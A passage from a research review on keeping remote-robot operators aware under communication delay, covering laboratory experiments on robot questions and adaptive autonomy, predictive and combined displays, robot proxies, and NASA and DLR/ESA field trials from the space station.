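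The probe also didn't match the robot's messages, which were about the colour in shortest supply relative to need. It tested whether players knew which colour they had most of. A player could think carefully about whether the robot should collect orange or pink and still not remember that blue was highest. This mismatch may have made questions look less useful here, whereas they may have looked too useful in the cargo experiments because the probe and the questions overlapped.

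The probe also did not ask about the robot. Players might have learned from the robot's questions what it was doing or would do next, which an operator responsible for a distant robot needs to know, without any effect on their scores. The experiment is therefore evidence that the questions did not help people remember their own stocks, but it does not show whether they helped people keep track of the robot.

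A few simple changes would make the test more informative. Sousa Silva and colleagues propose giving each person only one kind of robot and varying the probes, since players may have learned to watch the totals once they knew which questions to expect. Adding a second task would also help. Bezerra and colleagues later added a memory task to an online version of the game and found strong evidence that workload affected awareness (Bayes factor 27.6), so players can evidently lose track of the game if they have enough else to do.

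That follow-up compared ways of adjusting the robot's autonomy and reports no delay, so it is not a replication of the 2025 experiment. No newer experiment appears to have combined awareness probes, needless questions and a delay. Smith, a co-author of the 2025 paper, lists no such experiment in a CV from around the start of 2026 and describes the follow-up as still in preparation. The direct evidence on awareness under delay therefore comes from one experiment, by the same research group that proposed the idea.

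### From a game to the Moon and Mars

The delays were realistic for the Moon. Total pauses of 15 seconds per exchange slightly exceed most estimates of the lunar round trip, and 30-second pauses exceed all of them. The measured loss of time should carry over fairly well to real missions, because it depends mostly on how long the robot waits and how often. Flight controllers may answer faster or slower than students, but the signal delay is the same for both.

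The awareness result carries over less well, even to the Moon. The participants in the 2025 experiment were 21 years old on average and played short games with nothing at stake. They had no cargo schedule to attend to and no reason to look away for two hours. Flight controllers have far more training, but they supervise systems with many more parts than four coloured stocks. These differences could make questions either more or less useful to them.

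The game also lacked much of what makes it hard to stay aware during a delay. The delay affected the robot's video and messages, but the descriptions of the game mention no delay for the panel, which held the answers to the probes. Players could therefore answer correctly without predicting anything from outdated video. Sousa Silva and colleagues also note that people did the same tasks at the same rate whatever the delay. The finding that delay did not reduce awareness applies to a person whose own display stays current and who remains busy with the same job.

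Sousa Silva and colleagues cite a round trip of 6 to 40 minutes for communication with Mars and expect such delays to have entirely different consequences from those in their experiment. Six minutes is about as long as a whole game with an announcing robot and no delay. An operator would not watch a monitor for that long just to see the robot turn towards another folder. They would answer the robot's question, go back to other work and return to a changed situation, perhaps having forgotten why they chose as they did. The question might engage them when it arrived, but they would need their awareness again when the result came back, and neither experiment included a gap long enough to test whether any of it lasts.

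## Experiments on when to change autonomy and on alternatives to lowering it

In the experiments with needless questions, each robot used one way of communicating for a whole game, whether or not the player had lost track. Over a slow link, a question to an operator who already knows what is going on wastes a round trip. A robot could avoid this by lowering its autonomy only when the operator needs it, but then someone or something has to detect when that is.

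### A robot that chooses when to ask

In *Adaptive Model of Robot Performative Autonomy*, Williams describes a robot that predicts how aware its human teammate is. The robot asks questions when it predicts low awareness and carries on without asking when it predicts high awareness.

Bezerra and colleagues built an adaptive robot of this kind for their online resource game, which also gave players a memory task. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the most reward. The program set the robot's level of performed autonomy based on the player's awareness and workload, each scored from 0 to 3. At the low level the robot asked a selection question, and at the medium level it asked a confirmation question. In the group's earlier resource games, the high level meant an announcement. The reward favoured high awareness and low workload.

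A first experiment with 120 people supplied the data to train three algorithms. The best was Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward expected from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It earned a reward of 1.016, compared with 0.775 for deep Q-learning and 0.764 for soft actor-critic, which both use neural networks instead of a table. With 16 states and three actions, the table has only 48 entries, so the problem may have been too small for the neural networks to show any advantage.

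In a second experiment, another 120 people played with either the Q-learning robot or one that followed a simple rule based on the higher of the two scores. At 0 or 1, the robot asked a selection question, at 2 it asked for confirmation, and at 3 it acted with high autonomy. The rule therefore spared fully aware players from questions, but it also spared overloaded players, even those who didn't know what was happening.

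Unlike the rule, Q-learning had the robot ask these overloaded players a question. It also had the robot question players with the highest awareness and the lowest workload, who would seem to need questions least. In one part of the table, a one-step increase in a single score moved the robot from high autonomy straight to a selection question. Such jumps are hard to explain psychologically and may mean that the training data had too few examples of some states.

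Bezerra and colleagues expected adaptive communication to improve awareness, especially under higher workload, but they report no such gain in their conclusions. They found extreme evidence that the type of communication affected how long the game took (Bayes factor 829). They also found evidence against an effect on trust (0.13) or on how intelligent the robot seemed (0.085).

They concluded that matching the robot's autonomy to personal preference may be better than adapting it to awareness and workload. Players disagreed about how autonomous the robot should be. One would let it act freely "and not be burdened", while another wanted to choose the colours. Many found the robot's messages helpful but wanted more control over how often it sent them, and some found the rule-based robot confusing.

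Operators' preferences are a doubtful guide if the aim is awareness. The player who didn't want to be burdened may be the kind of operator who loses track, and letting them silence the robot would make that more likely. But an operator annoyed by the questions may answer without thinking, as the recruiter did with the temperature limit. A designer could let operators choose the form and timing of questions but keep a minimum number for important decisions.

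### Measuring the operator's state

An adaptive robot also needs a way to estimate its operator's state. An experimenter can measure awareness by interrupting a game with questions, but asking them every few minutes during real work would add to the operator's workload. Most adaptive systems therefore measure workload instead, which is a poor substitute because an operator with a light workload may be watching the robot closely or not paying attention.

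*SAHRTA* (2020) presents a system that adapts to the workload of someone supervising robots, and criticises the usual workload measures. Typical systems measure only mental workload and sort it into a few categories, but seeing, hearing, speaking and moving also contribute to the total. A system that responds to mental overload by switching from manual control to full autonomy may leave the operator with too little to do. Changing autonomy in small steps avoids this but takes longer to relieve the overload.

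Communication delay adds a problem that these experiments did not include. If the software that estimates the operator's state runs on the robot, data about the operator takes the full one-way delay to reach it, and any question it sends back takes just as long. With Mars at its farthest, the question would reach the operator 44 minutes after the lapse that prompted it. Software at the operator's end could detect the lapse immediately. It would receive data from the robot late, but no later than the operator does.

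### Letting the operator switch

A simpler approach is to let the operator decide when to take over. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at the University of Birmingham in which people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back under three forms of control. In the first they steered with a joystick, in the second they clicked on destinations for the robot to reach by itself, and in the third they could switch between the two whenever they liked.

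The experimenters worsened each kind of control in a different part of the maze. In one area, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner to worsen its autonomous driving. In another, they gave the operator ten cards showing pairs of three-dimensional objects and asked whether the objects in each pair were identical. Operators had to give the cards priority over the robot. The experimenters measured the effect of switching using averages for the 23 people with usable data.

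| Form of control | Time to finish | Collisions | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 seconds | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomous driving only | 483.9 seconds | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches freely | 413.6 seconds | 0.57 | 41.4 |

People who could switch autonomy levels were the fastest and had about as few collisions as with autonomous driving alone. Many preferred this mode and described it as more stressful but "more fun" because they felt more involved. Being responsible for a robot still took some attention, as participants needed 33.2 seconds for a set of cards without the robot and 39 to 42 seconds with it. These times did not differ significantly between the three forms of control.

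The experiment shows that people can make good use of a switch between autonomy levels, but Chiou and colleagues did not measure whether using it keeps them aware of the situation. Participants had been trained to drive the course without a collision, had a complete map, and were following the robot from the start. The team assumes that people can tell when to intervene if they understand the system and the situation well enough, but an operator who has spent two hours on a cargo schedule doesn't have that understanding.

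*Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2013) describes two sets of experiments in which people chose among a remote robot's autonomy modes. When people had poor awareness, they used autonomy more, and their performance fell even when the automation worked reliably. This suggests that operators with poor awareness may raise autonomy when they need to lower it. The project's report, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, adds that reducing operators' awareness increased their trust in the robot.

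These two effects could reinforce each other. An operator who loses track hands over more of the work, trusts the robot more, and then has even less reason to look. Some people in the experiment by Olatunji and colleagues took over to find out what their robot was doing, but they were already watching it and could see that something was unclear. Relying more on autonomy may also be sensible when the display shows too little for the operator to steer the robot well. In that case, the operator needs better information before they can use more control.

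### Letting the robot switch

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested a system in which either the operator or an automatic controller could change the level of autonomy. They again found that operators who could switch modes did better at navigation than those restricted to one. In its 2016 paper, the Birmingham group had suggested that such a controller might switch modes based on how the robot's progress toward its goal compares with the best progress it could be making.

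A trigger like this detects when a robot is in difficulty, but not when its operator has lost track of what it is doing. For example, a robot can inspect vents at full speed for two hours while its operator learns nothing about them. The controller would not intervene until the robot met an obstruction, and by then the operator would already have lost track of the inspection.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared letting the person decide when to change the robot's autonomy with letting the robot decide. People supervised a robot in a simulated office while doing a second task, and control shifted between steering the robot and monitoring it from a distance. The work was more efficient and workload was lower when the robot decided when to shift, but people reported better awareness when they decided themselves.

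This weakens the case for the proposed remedy, in which the robot initiates the change by lowering its own autonomy to help an inattentive operator. Much of the benefit may come from the operator's decision to take over, since it requires some thought about what the robot is doing. But participants rated their own awareness, and those who chose when to switch may simply have felt better informed. An awareness probe would help show whether they actually were.

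Over a slow link, the choice of trigger also affects what the robot does while it waits. If something goes wrong at the robot, the operator's first command arrives 2*d* + *r* later, whoever starts the switch. A robot that can start the switch itself can stop or move to a safe state at once, but if only the operator can start it, the robot continues with a plan that may be making the problem worse. With a 14-second round trip and an attentive operator, it might drive in the wrong direction for half a minute, and on a Mars link it could do so for most of an hour.

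A sensible division would be for the robot to make itself safe immediately and for the operator to decide how much control to take back. The 2025 experiment did not test this combination, and it left open whether operators would still report greater awareness if the robot acted first.

### Has anyone tested restoration?

None of these experiments deliberately let operators lose track of a robot and then lowered its autonomy to test whether the operators regained awareness. The closest laboratory precedent is the ten minutes of manual control tested by Parasuraman and colleagues, which involved an aircraft engine display.

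Among the experiments with robots, the adaptive game comes closest, because a low awareness score could lead to a question. The researchers could probably run a rough test on their existing data by taking moments when players had equally low scores and comparing their next scores after a question with those after an announcement. Starting from equal scores matters because people who have just done unusually badly tend to do better next time, whatever the robot does.

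The Q-learning table is only weak evidence of what such a test would find. When awareness and workload were both low, the table prescribed a confirmation question, while the rule prescribed a selection question. But the reward combined awareness with workload, so the confirmation question may have scored better because it was easier to answer, not because it gave players more information. Lapses in awareness are also mild in a short online game, where players never leave the screen for two hours.

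### Predicting where the robot is

All of these designs change how much the robot does for itself. Operators can also lose track of the robot because their displays show too little information or show it too late, and better displays can help without changing the robot's autonomy.

A predictive display estimates the current situation from delayed images and the commands already sent. In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, by Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, 12 students drove a real rover around obstacles with its video delayed by 3 seconds to imitate driving on the Moon. A computer recorded their commands and used them to estimate the rover's current position.

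The researchers tried two displays. One cropped and stretched the delayed picture to imitate the view from the rover's estimated position. It worked well on straight stretches but distorted the scene in sharp turns. The other left the delayed picture unchanged and drew a green outline at the rover's estimated current position and white outlines at its recent positions. The green outline moved as soon as the driver touched the controls.

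Both displays closed at least half of the gap in median driving time between delayed and live video. Drivers also rated their workload lower with either display than with plain delayed video, and lower with the outline than with the other display. The displays' benefit may be larger than measured, because everyone drove with live video last, when they had the most practice. The number of collisions showed no trend.

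Matheson and colleagues did not measure awareness, but a predictive display supports part of level 3 because it does some of the predicting for the operator. But the display's calculation assumed flat ground and a rover that followed the driver's commands exactly. At the planned top speed of 20 kilometres per hour, the display has to predict about 17 metres of travel, and each new picture corrects the last error. With a delay of many minutes, errors would build up for much longer before being corrected.

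A more autonomous robot is also harder to predict, because the operator's commands no longer determine its path. To predict the path, the display would need a copy of the robot's planning software, and it would still miss anything the robot had discovered since its last message. If a vent were blocked, the display could show the robot's expected position, but it would show the vent as clear until the robot's report of the blockage arrived.

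### Combining the map and the video

Many robot displays put the camera video in one window and the map in another, so operators must work out how the two fit together. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, combined them into one three-dimensional scene. The map forms the floor, with obstacles standing up from it. A model of the robot sits at its current position, and the video appears on a panel in front of it, in the direction the camera is pointing. The operator views the scene from slightly above and behind the robot.

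This helps with delay because much of the scene, such as the walls, doesn't change. A video frame shows only what was in front of the camera at one moment, while the map keeps every wall the robot has found, including those behind it. An operator can therefore plan a turn from the map even if the latest frame is old.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the display with 18 people, who drove a simulated robot through mazes with delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second. The table compares its results with those for separate windows.

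| Delay | Reduction in driving time | Reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 84% |
| 0.5 seconds | 26% | 65% |
| 1 second | 19% | 27% |

People using the combined display finished about as quickly as people using separate windows with half a second less delay. But the combined display's advantage in avoiding collisions shrank quickly as the delay grew. The longest delay tested was 1 second, so the test provides little evidence about a lunar round trip of 5 to 14 seconds, and people would probably not steer by hand over such a link.

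The display used no prediction in this test. In another experiment, with a 1-second delay, Nielsen and colleagues added quickening, which moves the model of the robot as soon as the operator gives a command, much as the green outline does. That display showed only the obstacles that the robot's sensors were detecting at the time, with no map of the whole area. Nielsen and colleagues left combining quickening with a map for future work.

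Nielsen and colleagues designed the interface to improve awareness, but they measured driving, so its effect on awareness is an inference. Another of their results is relevant to the experiments with questions. When people drove through a simulated maze with the video and map in separate windows, they were slower than with the map alone. With the combined display, adding video did not slow them down. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for the operator's attention.

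If the questions in the cargo experiments helped mainly by making people look at the right window, a better layout might provide some of the same benefit without making the robot wait for an answer. But a combined display can only merge information about the robot. It would not show a cargo schedule and a blocked vent in the same scene, and it would not help an operator who never looks at it.

### A stand-in for the robot

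A robot proxy is software at the operator's end that stands in for the distant robot while people plan its work, and comments on a plan before they send it. *Robot-Proxy Grounding* (Stubbs, 2008) addresses exploration robotics, where people usually send a sequence of actions, the robot carries it out and returns data, and they write the next sequence. To write good plans, they need a detailed understanding of how the robot works. The proxy was developed after scientists who commanded a rover in the Atacama Desert were observed to often lack this understanding.

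Suppose a scientist plans a measurement that the robot cannot make from its planned position. Without a proxy, the scientist finds out after the robot has received the plan, failed to carry it out and sent back the results. At Mars this takes at least a round trip and may take a day of work. A proxy can reveal the mistake in seconds because its reply does not cross the link. It is the only one of the three alternatives that responds as quickly at Mars as at the Moon.

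*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) tested a robot proxy with people doing an exploration task. Those who had the proxy performed better and understood more accurately what the robot could do. Stubbs then built a full planning system around a proxy. In tests, people who used the system were more efficient, collected better data and knew more about the robot's internal state and surroundings than people without it.

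The second result is the closest any of these alternatives comes to a direct gain in awareness. It doesn't show whether people learned more because the proxy told them things or because its comments made them think about their plans. The same doubt applies to the comparison between questions and silence in the cargo experiments. Planning also happens before the robot acts, so the result is more relevant to starting a job well informed than to recovering when something breaks.

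A proxy has only the information that its designers built into it and that the robot has reported. It could warn an operator that the robot's battery is too low for a repair, provided the last battery reading had arrived, but it could not detect that the vent was blocked. A proxy with outdated information could also approve a bad plan, and the operator might trust the plan more because the proxy had approved it.

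### Information or attention

The three alternatives mostly supply missing information, while a question from the robot can also regain the operator's attention. In the experiments with predictive displays and combined maps, people were driving the robot and had good reason to watch the screen, so the results don't show how to reach an operator who has turned to other work. If passive thinking is the main cause of lost awareness, as Endsley and Kiris judged, a better display won't get an operator to look at the screen, though it will help them recover faster once they do.

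The proxy is a partial exception because it involves the operator in making a plan. It could also ask the questions that the robot doesn't need answered. The robot would keep working and report its decisions, and the proxy would ask the operator what the robot should do next before revealing what the robot had chosen. When Mars is farthest from Earth, this would save the nearly four and a half hours that a robot would lose by asking six such questions itself and waiting for the answers.

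None of these experiments tried this. Its obvious weakness is that the robot would usually have acted by the time the operator answered, so a good answer could correct only the next decision. Operators who noticed this might treat the questions as a quiz and stop taking them seriously. A proxy could keep them interested by passing any disagreement on to the robot, which could then stop at the next safe point and wait for instructions. The robot would then lose time only when the operator disagreed with it.

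## Field trials and robots commanded from orbit

The robot proxy grew out of a problem that researchers saw in the field. In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) describe observing scientists for two years as they directed a distant rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. Field trials like this one show how operators work with real robots on real terrain, but they make it hard to separate causes because participants are few and are not randomly assigned to levels of autonomy.

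### Misunderstandings in the Atacama Desert

The scientists sent the rover a plan, waited for its data and then wrote the next plan, so a misunderstanding could go unnoticed for a whole cycle. This made the work resemble operations over a long delay, even though a radio signal from Chile takes only a fraction of a second.

Stubbs and colleagues studied what disrupted what they call common ground, an accurate and shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions. They found that the causes changed with the rover's autonomy. At lower autonomy, the scientists mainly lacked context. They knew what they had told the rover to do, but not enough about its surroundings to make sense of the results. At higher autonomy, they more often failed to understand why the rover had done something.

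Reducing autonomy therefore changed the kind of misunderstanding but did not eliminate misunderstandings. The study can't show how much of the change was due to autonomy, because the scientists also gained experience with the rover over two years.

The difference matters when an operator turns from a cargo schedule to a blocked vent. If they take back the decisions, they will know the reasons for everything the robot does from then on. But they will also need more context than before, such as where the loose cables are when they steer the robot's arm. A robot that hands over control without sending recent pictures may replace one misunderstanding with another. Asking the operator to select an option without sending pictures has a similar weakness.

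### Three astronauts and a rover

Another way to reduce delay is to move the operator closer to the robot. Fong, Bualat and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Astronaut-Controlled Telerobotic Operation of Rovers from the International Space Station*, expect a round-trip delay of 10 to 20 seconds for a lunar rover commanded from Earth through the Deep Space Network. For an astronaut in a spacecraft beyond the Moon's far side, the delay would be less than half a second.

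NASA tested the idea in the summer of 2013, using the space station in place of the spacecraft. Three astronauts each spent about two hours commanding K10, a four-wheeled rover at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, as if they were setting up a radio telescope on the Moon. None had used the rover before, and each trained for an hour right before their session. The round-trip delay was 0.5 to 0.75 seconds.

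*Surface Telerobotics*, by Bualat, Fong and colleagues, describes two ways the astronauts could control the rover. They mostly used supervisory control. They chose a prepared sequence of drives and photographs, sent it to the rover, and watched its progress on a three-dimensional map. They could also switch to manual control and send single commands, such as driving forward one metre or turning 45 degrees. A team on the ground wrote the sequences beforehand and dealt with major problems during the drives, while the astronauts handled minor ones.

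The team planned three kinds of trouble for the astronauts to handle: obstacles in the rover's path, poor photographs and low power. When an obstacle trapped the rover, the astronaut had to drive it out manually. This lowered the rover's autonomy in response to a fault, and all the astronauts' interventions succeeded. Manually driving out of traps took about 8 minutes (16%) of the 50-minute first phase of the first session.

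This still does not test whether lost awareness can be restored, because the astronauts had been following the rover from the start and had trained for these same problems less than three hours earlier.

The form of manual control is more useful to designers of slow links. An operator who sends single commands can move the rover and wait for the result, so a longer delay slows the work but doesn't make the rover uncontrollable. If freeing a rover takes 20 commands, a 14-second lunar round trip adds less than five minutes of waiting. With Mars at its farthest, the wait would be more than 14 hours.

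### Awareness and workload in the NASA tests

NASA measured awareness more thoroughly than the experiments with needless questions did. At random moments, the rover paused and the astronaut turned to a second laptop to answer SAGAT questions covering all three levels of awareness. The probe in the resource game included no questions about the robot. To write NASA's questions, Bualat and colleagues identified the decisions the astronauts would have to make and what they needed to know about the rover's location, activity, surroundings and status, and about the mission as a whole. Fong, in slides also titled *Surface Telerobotics*, lists awareness of the intent and outcome of the rover's autonomous actions among the abilities the tests were meant to demonstrate.

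Fong and colleagues report that each astronaut maintained all three levels of awareness more than 67% of the time. The astronauts rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which runs from 1 to 10 and is based on how much capacity a person has left for other tasks. A rating of 3 means the person has enough capacity left for all desirable additional tasks.

| Session | Astronaut | Main work | Workload rating |
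|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Chris Cassidy | Surveying the site, starting to lay out the telescope | 2 to 3 |
| July 2013 | Luca Parmitano | Laying out the telescope, starting to photograph it | 2 |
| August 2013 | Karen Nyberg | Finishing the layout, photographing the telescope | 1 to 2 |

So people can supervise a fairly autonomous rover over a short delay with good awareness and little effort. The tests can't show whether more or less autonomy would have been better, because every astronaut used the same combination of supervisory and manual control. The awareness figure is also rough because it comes from few questionnaires. Cassidy filled out eight, and the other two sessions were about as long, so they probably produced a similar number.

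Awareness was lower in the third session than in the first. Fong and colleagues had expected this, because they made each session harder than the last. But workload also fell, when harder sessions should have raised it. Cassidy, who reported the highest workload, also took longer than the others to start sequences and to inspect pictures of the telescope. Perhaps Cassidy was more involved, which would fit the theory that engagement takes effort and improves awareness. But each session had a different astronaut, so differences between people could explain the whole pattern.

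The measurements may have raised awareness too. According to Fong and colleagues' conference slides, questionnaires about awareness and workload took up 15% to 38% of each phase, while the rover spent 23% to 34% of it on planned tasks. In at least one phase, then, the astronaut spent longer answering questions than the rover spent on planned work. Having to report regularly where the rover is and what it will do next gives an operator a good reason to keep checking. The questionnaires could have had much the same effect as needless questions from a robot, and an operator on a real mission would not have to fill them in.

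In interviews afterwards, participants named the three-dimensional display as a main reason for the high awareness. This supports the case for better displays, although nobody tried the same work without the three-dimensional one.

### What happened when contact was lost

Fong and colleagues suggest that the low workload might allow astronauts to do other work while supervising a rover. Operators lose track of the robot in this situation, but no test deliberately created it. It happened once by accident, when someone called Parmitano away in the middle of a sequence. That sequence took longer than usual, but the results do not include a separate awareness score for when he returned.

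The breaks in contact were also a missed opportunity to measure how quickly operators recover awareness. Bualat, Carey and colleagues (2014), in *Preparing for Crew-Control of Surface Robots from Orbit*, report that each session had several breaks, lasting from 1 to 20 minutes. By the end of a 20-minute break, an operator's latest data is about as old as data arriving from Mars. But work stopped during the breaks, so the astronauts had little to catch up on when the signal returned. If the rover had kept working by itself, the team could have used awareness probes just after each break to measure recovery and compare it under manual and supervisory control.

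Fong and colleagues also note that the tasks needed relatively little human intervention. Photographing a site and unrolling film along a planned path suit a robot that follows sequences. They recommend further tests with less predictable work, such as field geology, in which astronauts would need to switch control modes more often.

### A simulated lunar survey

*Science and exploration of the moon enabled by surface telerobotics* (2021) reached much the same conclusions with a different rover. Operators drove a small Turtle rover to survey simulated lunar terrain at the Lunares habitat in Piła, Poland. The paper favours interactive monitoring, in which the operator sends a sequence of tasks and follows the rover's progress, together with safeguarded driving, in which the rover guards against hazards as it moves.

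Participants completed every task and kept high awareness with little effort, which they credited partly to the display. As the tasks became harder, awareness fell and workload rose. Because workload rose, difficulty is a more convincing explanation for the loss of awareness here than in the NASA tests.

Both studies support a middle level of autonomy, at which the robot drives while the person follows along and can step in. Their evidence is not entirely independent, because the Polish simulation closely followed NASA's design, with the same mission phases and the same plan for making tasks harder. Completing the tasks also shows only that the method is good enough, not that it is better than the alternatives. The paper concludes that such rovers need more work before they can run reliably for weeks or over kilometres.

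### From task commands to force feedback

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA) tested both high and low robot autonomy. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments of 2017 and 2018, astronauts on the space station chose tasks for Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot in Germany, and the robot worked out the movements. In *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*, Schmaus (2019) describes the aim as a robot that acts as a coworker rather than an extension of a tool, with the person still in charge of planning the mission. This was meant to reduce workload considerably.

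Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), by three researchers from DLR and ESA, reports that some astronauts found the interface limiting at times and wished for more immersion. They may have felt out of the loop, or they may have fully understood the situation and wanted to do something that the list of commands didn't offer. A designer would respond to the first complaint with more information or involvement, and to the second with more commands.

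The next experiment, Analog-1 in 2019, gave the astronaut direct control. Parmitano, who had supervised K10 six years earlier, drove a rover with a joystick and moved its arm with a device strapped to one hand. When the arm touched a rock, the device pushed back. According to Robohub, these forces were crucial to Parmitano's understanding of the situation because limited bandwidth reduced video quality. Parmitano had both more direct control and more information, so either could have caused any gain in awareness.

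Delays of up to a second were typical, though Robohub does not specify whether this was one-way or round-trip. Even a short delay makes force feedback difficult. By the time the astronaut feels the arm touch something, the arm may already have pushed too hard. The astronaut then reacts to an old force, and the reactions of astronaut and arm can amplify each other until the arm moves dangerously.

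To prevent this, the researchers' system tracks the energy the astronaut puts in, multiplying the force of the hand by its speed and adding up the result over time. It sends this figure to the robot with the movement command. If the arm is about to pass more energy to its surroundings than the astronaut supplied, the robot slows it down. The system applies the same check in the other direction and weakens the force on the astronaut's hand when necessary. This keeps both ends safe, but at times the arm moves more slowly than the hand, and the astronaut feels less force than the arm meets.

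Parmitano, working with full immersion, completed all the assigned sampling tasks and then asked whether the robot could do more by itself. Astronauts who had earlier used task-level commands had asked for more immersion. The simplest explanation is that each arrangement suited some parts of the work and was tiresome for others. Neither request is evidence about which arrangement left astronauts more aware.

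### Letting the astronaut choose

DLR and ESA responded with scalable autonomy, which lets the operator decide how much the robot does on its own. *MOSAIC* (2026), which presents an architecture for teams of different robots, defines a scalable autonomy system as one whose level of autonomy people can raise or lower at any time.

The first trial took place on Mount Etna in the summer of 2022. Thomas Reiter, a former astronaut, sat in a control room in Catania and commanded a rover on a lava field 2,700 metres above sea level. He could drive the rover with a joystick or place markers on a map for it to reach by itself. To collect rocks, he could steer the arm with force feedback or let the system recognise and pick up a rock automatically.

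Reiter used automatic rock collection a lot but liked automatic driving less. According to Robohub, this indicates that automatic driving took more effort than the joystick. Choosing a rock replaces many careful arm movements with one command. Steering a rover around a lava field is much easier than moving the arm, and an operator who uses automatic driving has to place the markers and then check that the rover is following them. The researchers suspect that trust, the quality of the automation and the feedback on the screen are also factors.

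They expect that as the delay grows, operators will find it harder to feel immersed in the robot's surroundings and autonomy will become more attractive. On a lunar link with a 14-second round trip, Reiter might well have preferred the markers.

The Surface Avatar series then extended the idea to teams of robots. Albu-Schäffer, Leidner and colleagues report that astronauts could choose between direct control, shared control (the person and the robot each contribute to a movement) and supervised autonomy (the robot carries out a task by itself). In July 2023, Frank Rubio used three robots to unload a lander, install a seismic sensor and survey a mock Martian landscape in Bavaria. DLR (2023) reports that he finished every task in the two hours available.

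A session with Marcus Wandt in January 2024 aimed to find out how time delays affect robot control, according to DLR's *Four-legged friends and other robots* (2024). Later that year, crew members spent two days mostly collecting and handling rock samples. DLR says that switching between direct control and supervised autonomy let them gather samples from different places.

### The final session in 2025

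The series ended on 24 July 2025, when Jonny Kim commanded four robots from the station. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) and ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* together describe in fair detail what Kim delegated and what he did directly.

Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, searched for sample containers by itself and took them to a handover station. Kim guided Rollin' Justin from there to the lander using both direct control and preset commands. Both robots could move at the same time, which the team had long wanted. Spot once failed to grasp a container, but it detected the failure and succeeded on its second try.

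ESA presents this recovery as a gain in robustness, and it saved Kim some work. It also shows how an operator can lose track of a robot even when nothing goes wrong. If Spot needs a second try at every container because its gripper is wearing out, Kim might not find out until Spot fails completely. A short announcement of each failed grasp would keep the benefit of the recovery and help the operator notice the trend.

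Kim then drove a rover to a cave, cleared a boulder from the entrance with the rover's arm, and set down Bert, a smaller four-legged robot. The team had disabled one of Bert's legs without warning. Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated them until Bert found one that worked on three legs. This is close to collaborative control, except that Kim could immediately see the effect of each rating.

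Kim chose to steer Bert manually in the cave, using the joystick and looking through the robot's cameras. DLR does not give the reason, but direct control would make sense because the cave was unfamiliar, Bert was walking in a way it had just learned, and explorers may not know where to go until they see what is there. Kim may also have been curious. Kim also used direct control for a more routine job, making the rover pick up a sample container and place it in the handover station.

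DLR reports that Kim completed all the tasks, including optional ones, in two and a half hours. Neither DLR nor ESA reports results from awareness probes. The session shows that a well-prepared person can move between levels of autonomy and cope with an unexpected fault, but Kim had been handling Bert moments before the fault appeared. The team could have run a better test with Spot by hiding the display while Kim was busy with Rollin' Justin, asking where Spot was and what it would do next, and then having Kim take over Spot's search.

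### Who calls for the change

Operators took direct control for different reasons in these trials. In 2013, the rover was trapped and the astronauts had instructions to drive it out. On Etna, using the joystick took less effort. In the cave, direct control followed a fault, but Kim had already found a new way for Bert to walk. None of the accounts describes an astronaut taking over to find out what a robot was doing, as some people did when steering a robot through a mock apartment.

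This may be because the astronauts rarely lost track. They had an experiment to complete in about two hours, nothing else to do for most of that time, and staff on the ground following every step. An operator in this position chooses a level of autonomy to suit the task, but one who has lost track also needs an alert that a change is necessary.

Leidner (2023) describes a partial solution from Surface Avatar's designers, in which a robot working by itself interprets the state of its task and informs the crew about errors so that they can take over directly. The alert would reach an astronaut who was paying attention to another robot, which a voluntary switch cannot do. However, like a switch triggered by slow progress, the alert would come only after something had gone wrong, and a robot that misjudged its own state might not send one.

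An astronaut in orbit can take control of the robot's arm within a second of the alert and investigate the problem by touch and sight, which an operator on Earth could not do with a robot on Mars.

### Few operators and short delays

NASA's rover tests had three operators and Analog-1 had one. ESA lists six astronauts for the whole Surface Avatar series, in which the robots and tasks changed from session to session. With so few operators, one unusually attentive or experienced person can determine the result. Astronauts are also highly selected, so even a consistent result might not apply to flight controllers on a night shift.

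Even with more operators, a study could not isolate the effect of autonomy level if the operators chose it themselves. People tend to take direct control when a job is awkward or something has gone wrong, and delegate when it is easy. Suppose Kim had scored worse on awareness probes during direct control than during delegation. The cause could have been the attention the joystick takes or the difficulty of working in a dark cave. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to randomly assign operators to take over or continue supervising.

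The delays also limit how far the results apply. A lunar round trip of 14 seconds is at least 18 times as long as the delay in NASA's tests, and the longest Mars round trip is more than 3,500 times as long. ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth* presents astronauts in orbit as the alternative to direct control from Earth. The trials are therefore good evidence for a crew orbiting the Moon or Mars. For an empty station operated from Earth, they offer some ideas about displays and single-step commands, but no direct evidence that taking back control restores awareness.

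Some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. The force-feedback controller is still aboard the station, and ESA suggests it could support future operations. A team could add an artificial delay of 14 seconds, give the operator an hour of other work while a robot worked alone, then stage a fault. Half the operators, chosen at random, would take over with single-step commands, and the rest would receive the robot's report and continue to supervise. Testing the operators' awareness before the fault, just after it and ten minutes later would show whether it had fallen and which group recovered it faster. Flight controllers on the ground could also take part, which would provide far more operators than the station's crew.

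## Mission records and the views of space robot operators

The astronauts in the field trials worked over short links for about two hours at a time. Teams on Earth have run robots on Mars and on the outside of the space station for years, with real delays and hardware that is hard to replace. Their records could contain a case in which a team deliberately lowered a robot's autonomy because people had lost track of it, and then saw their awareness improve. Such a case would be the best evidence for the remedy.

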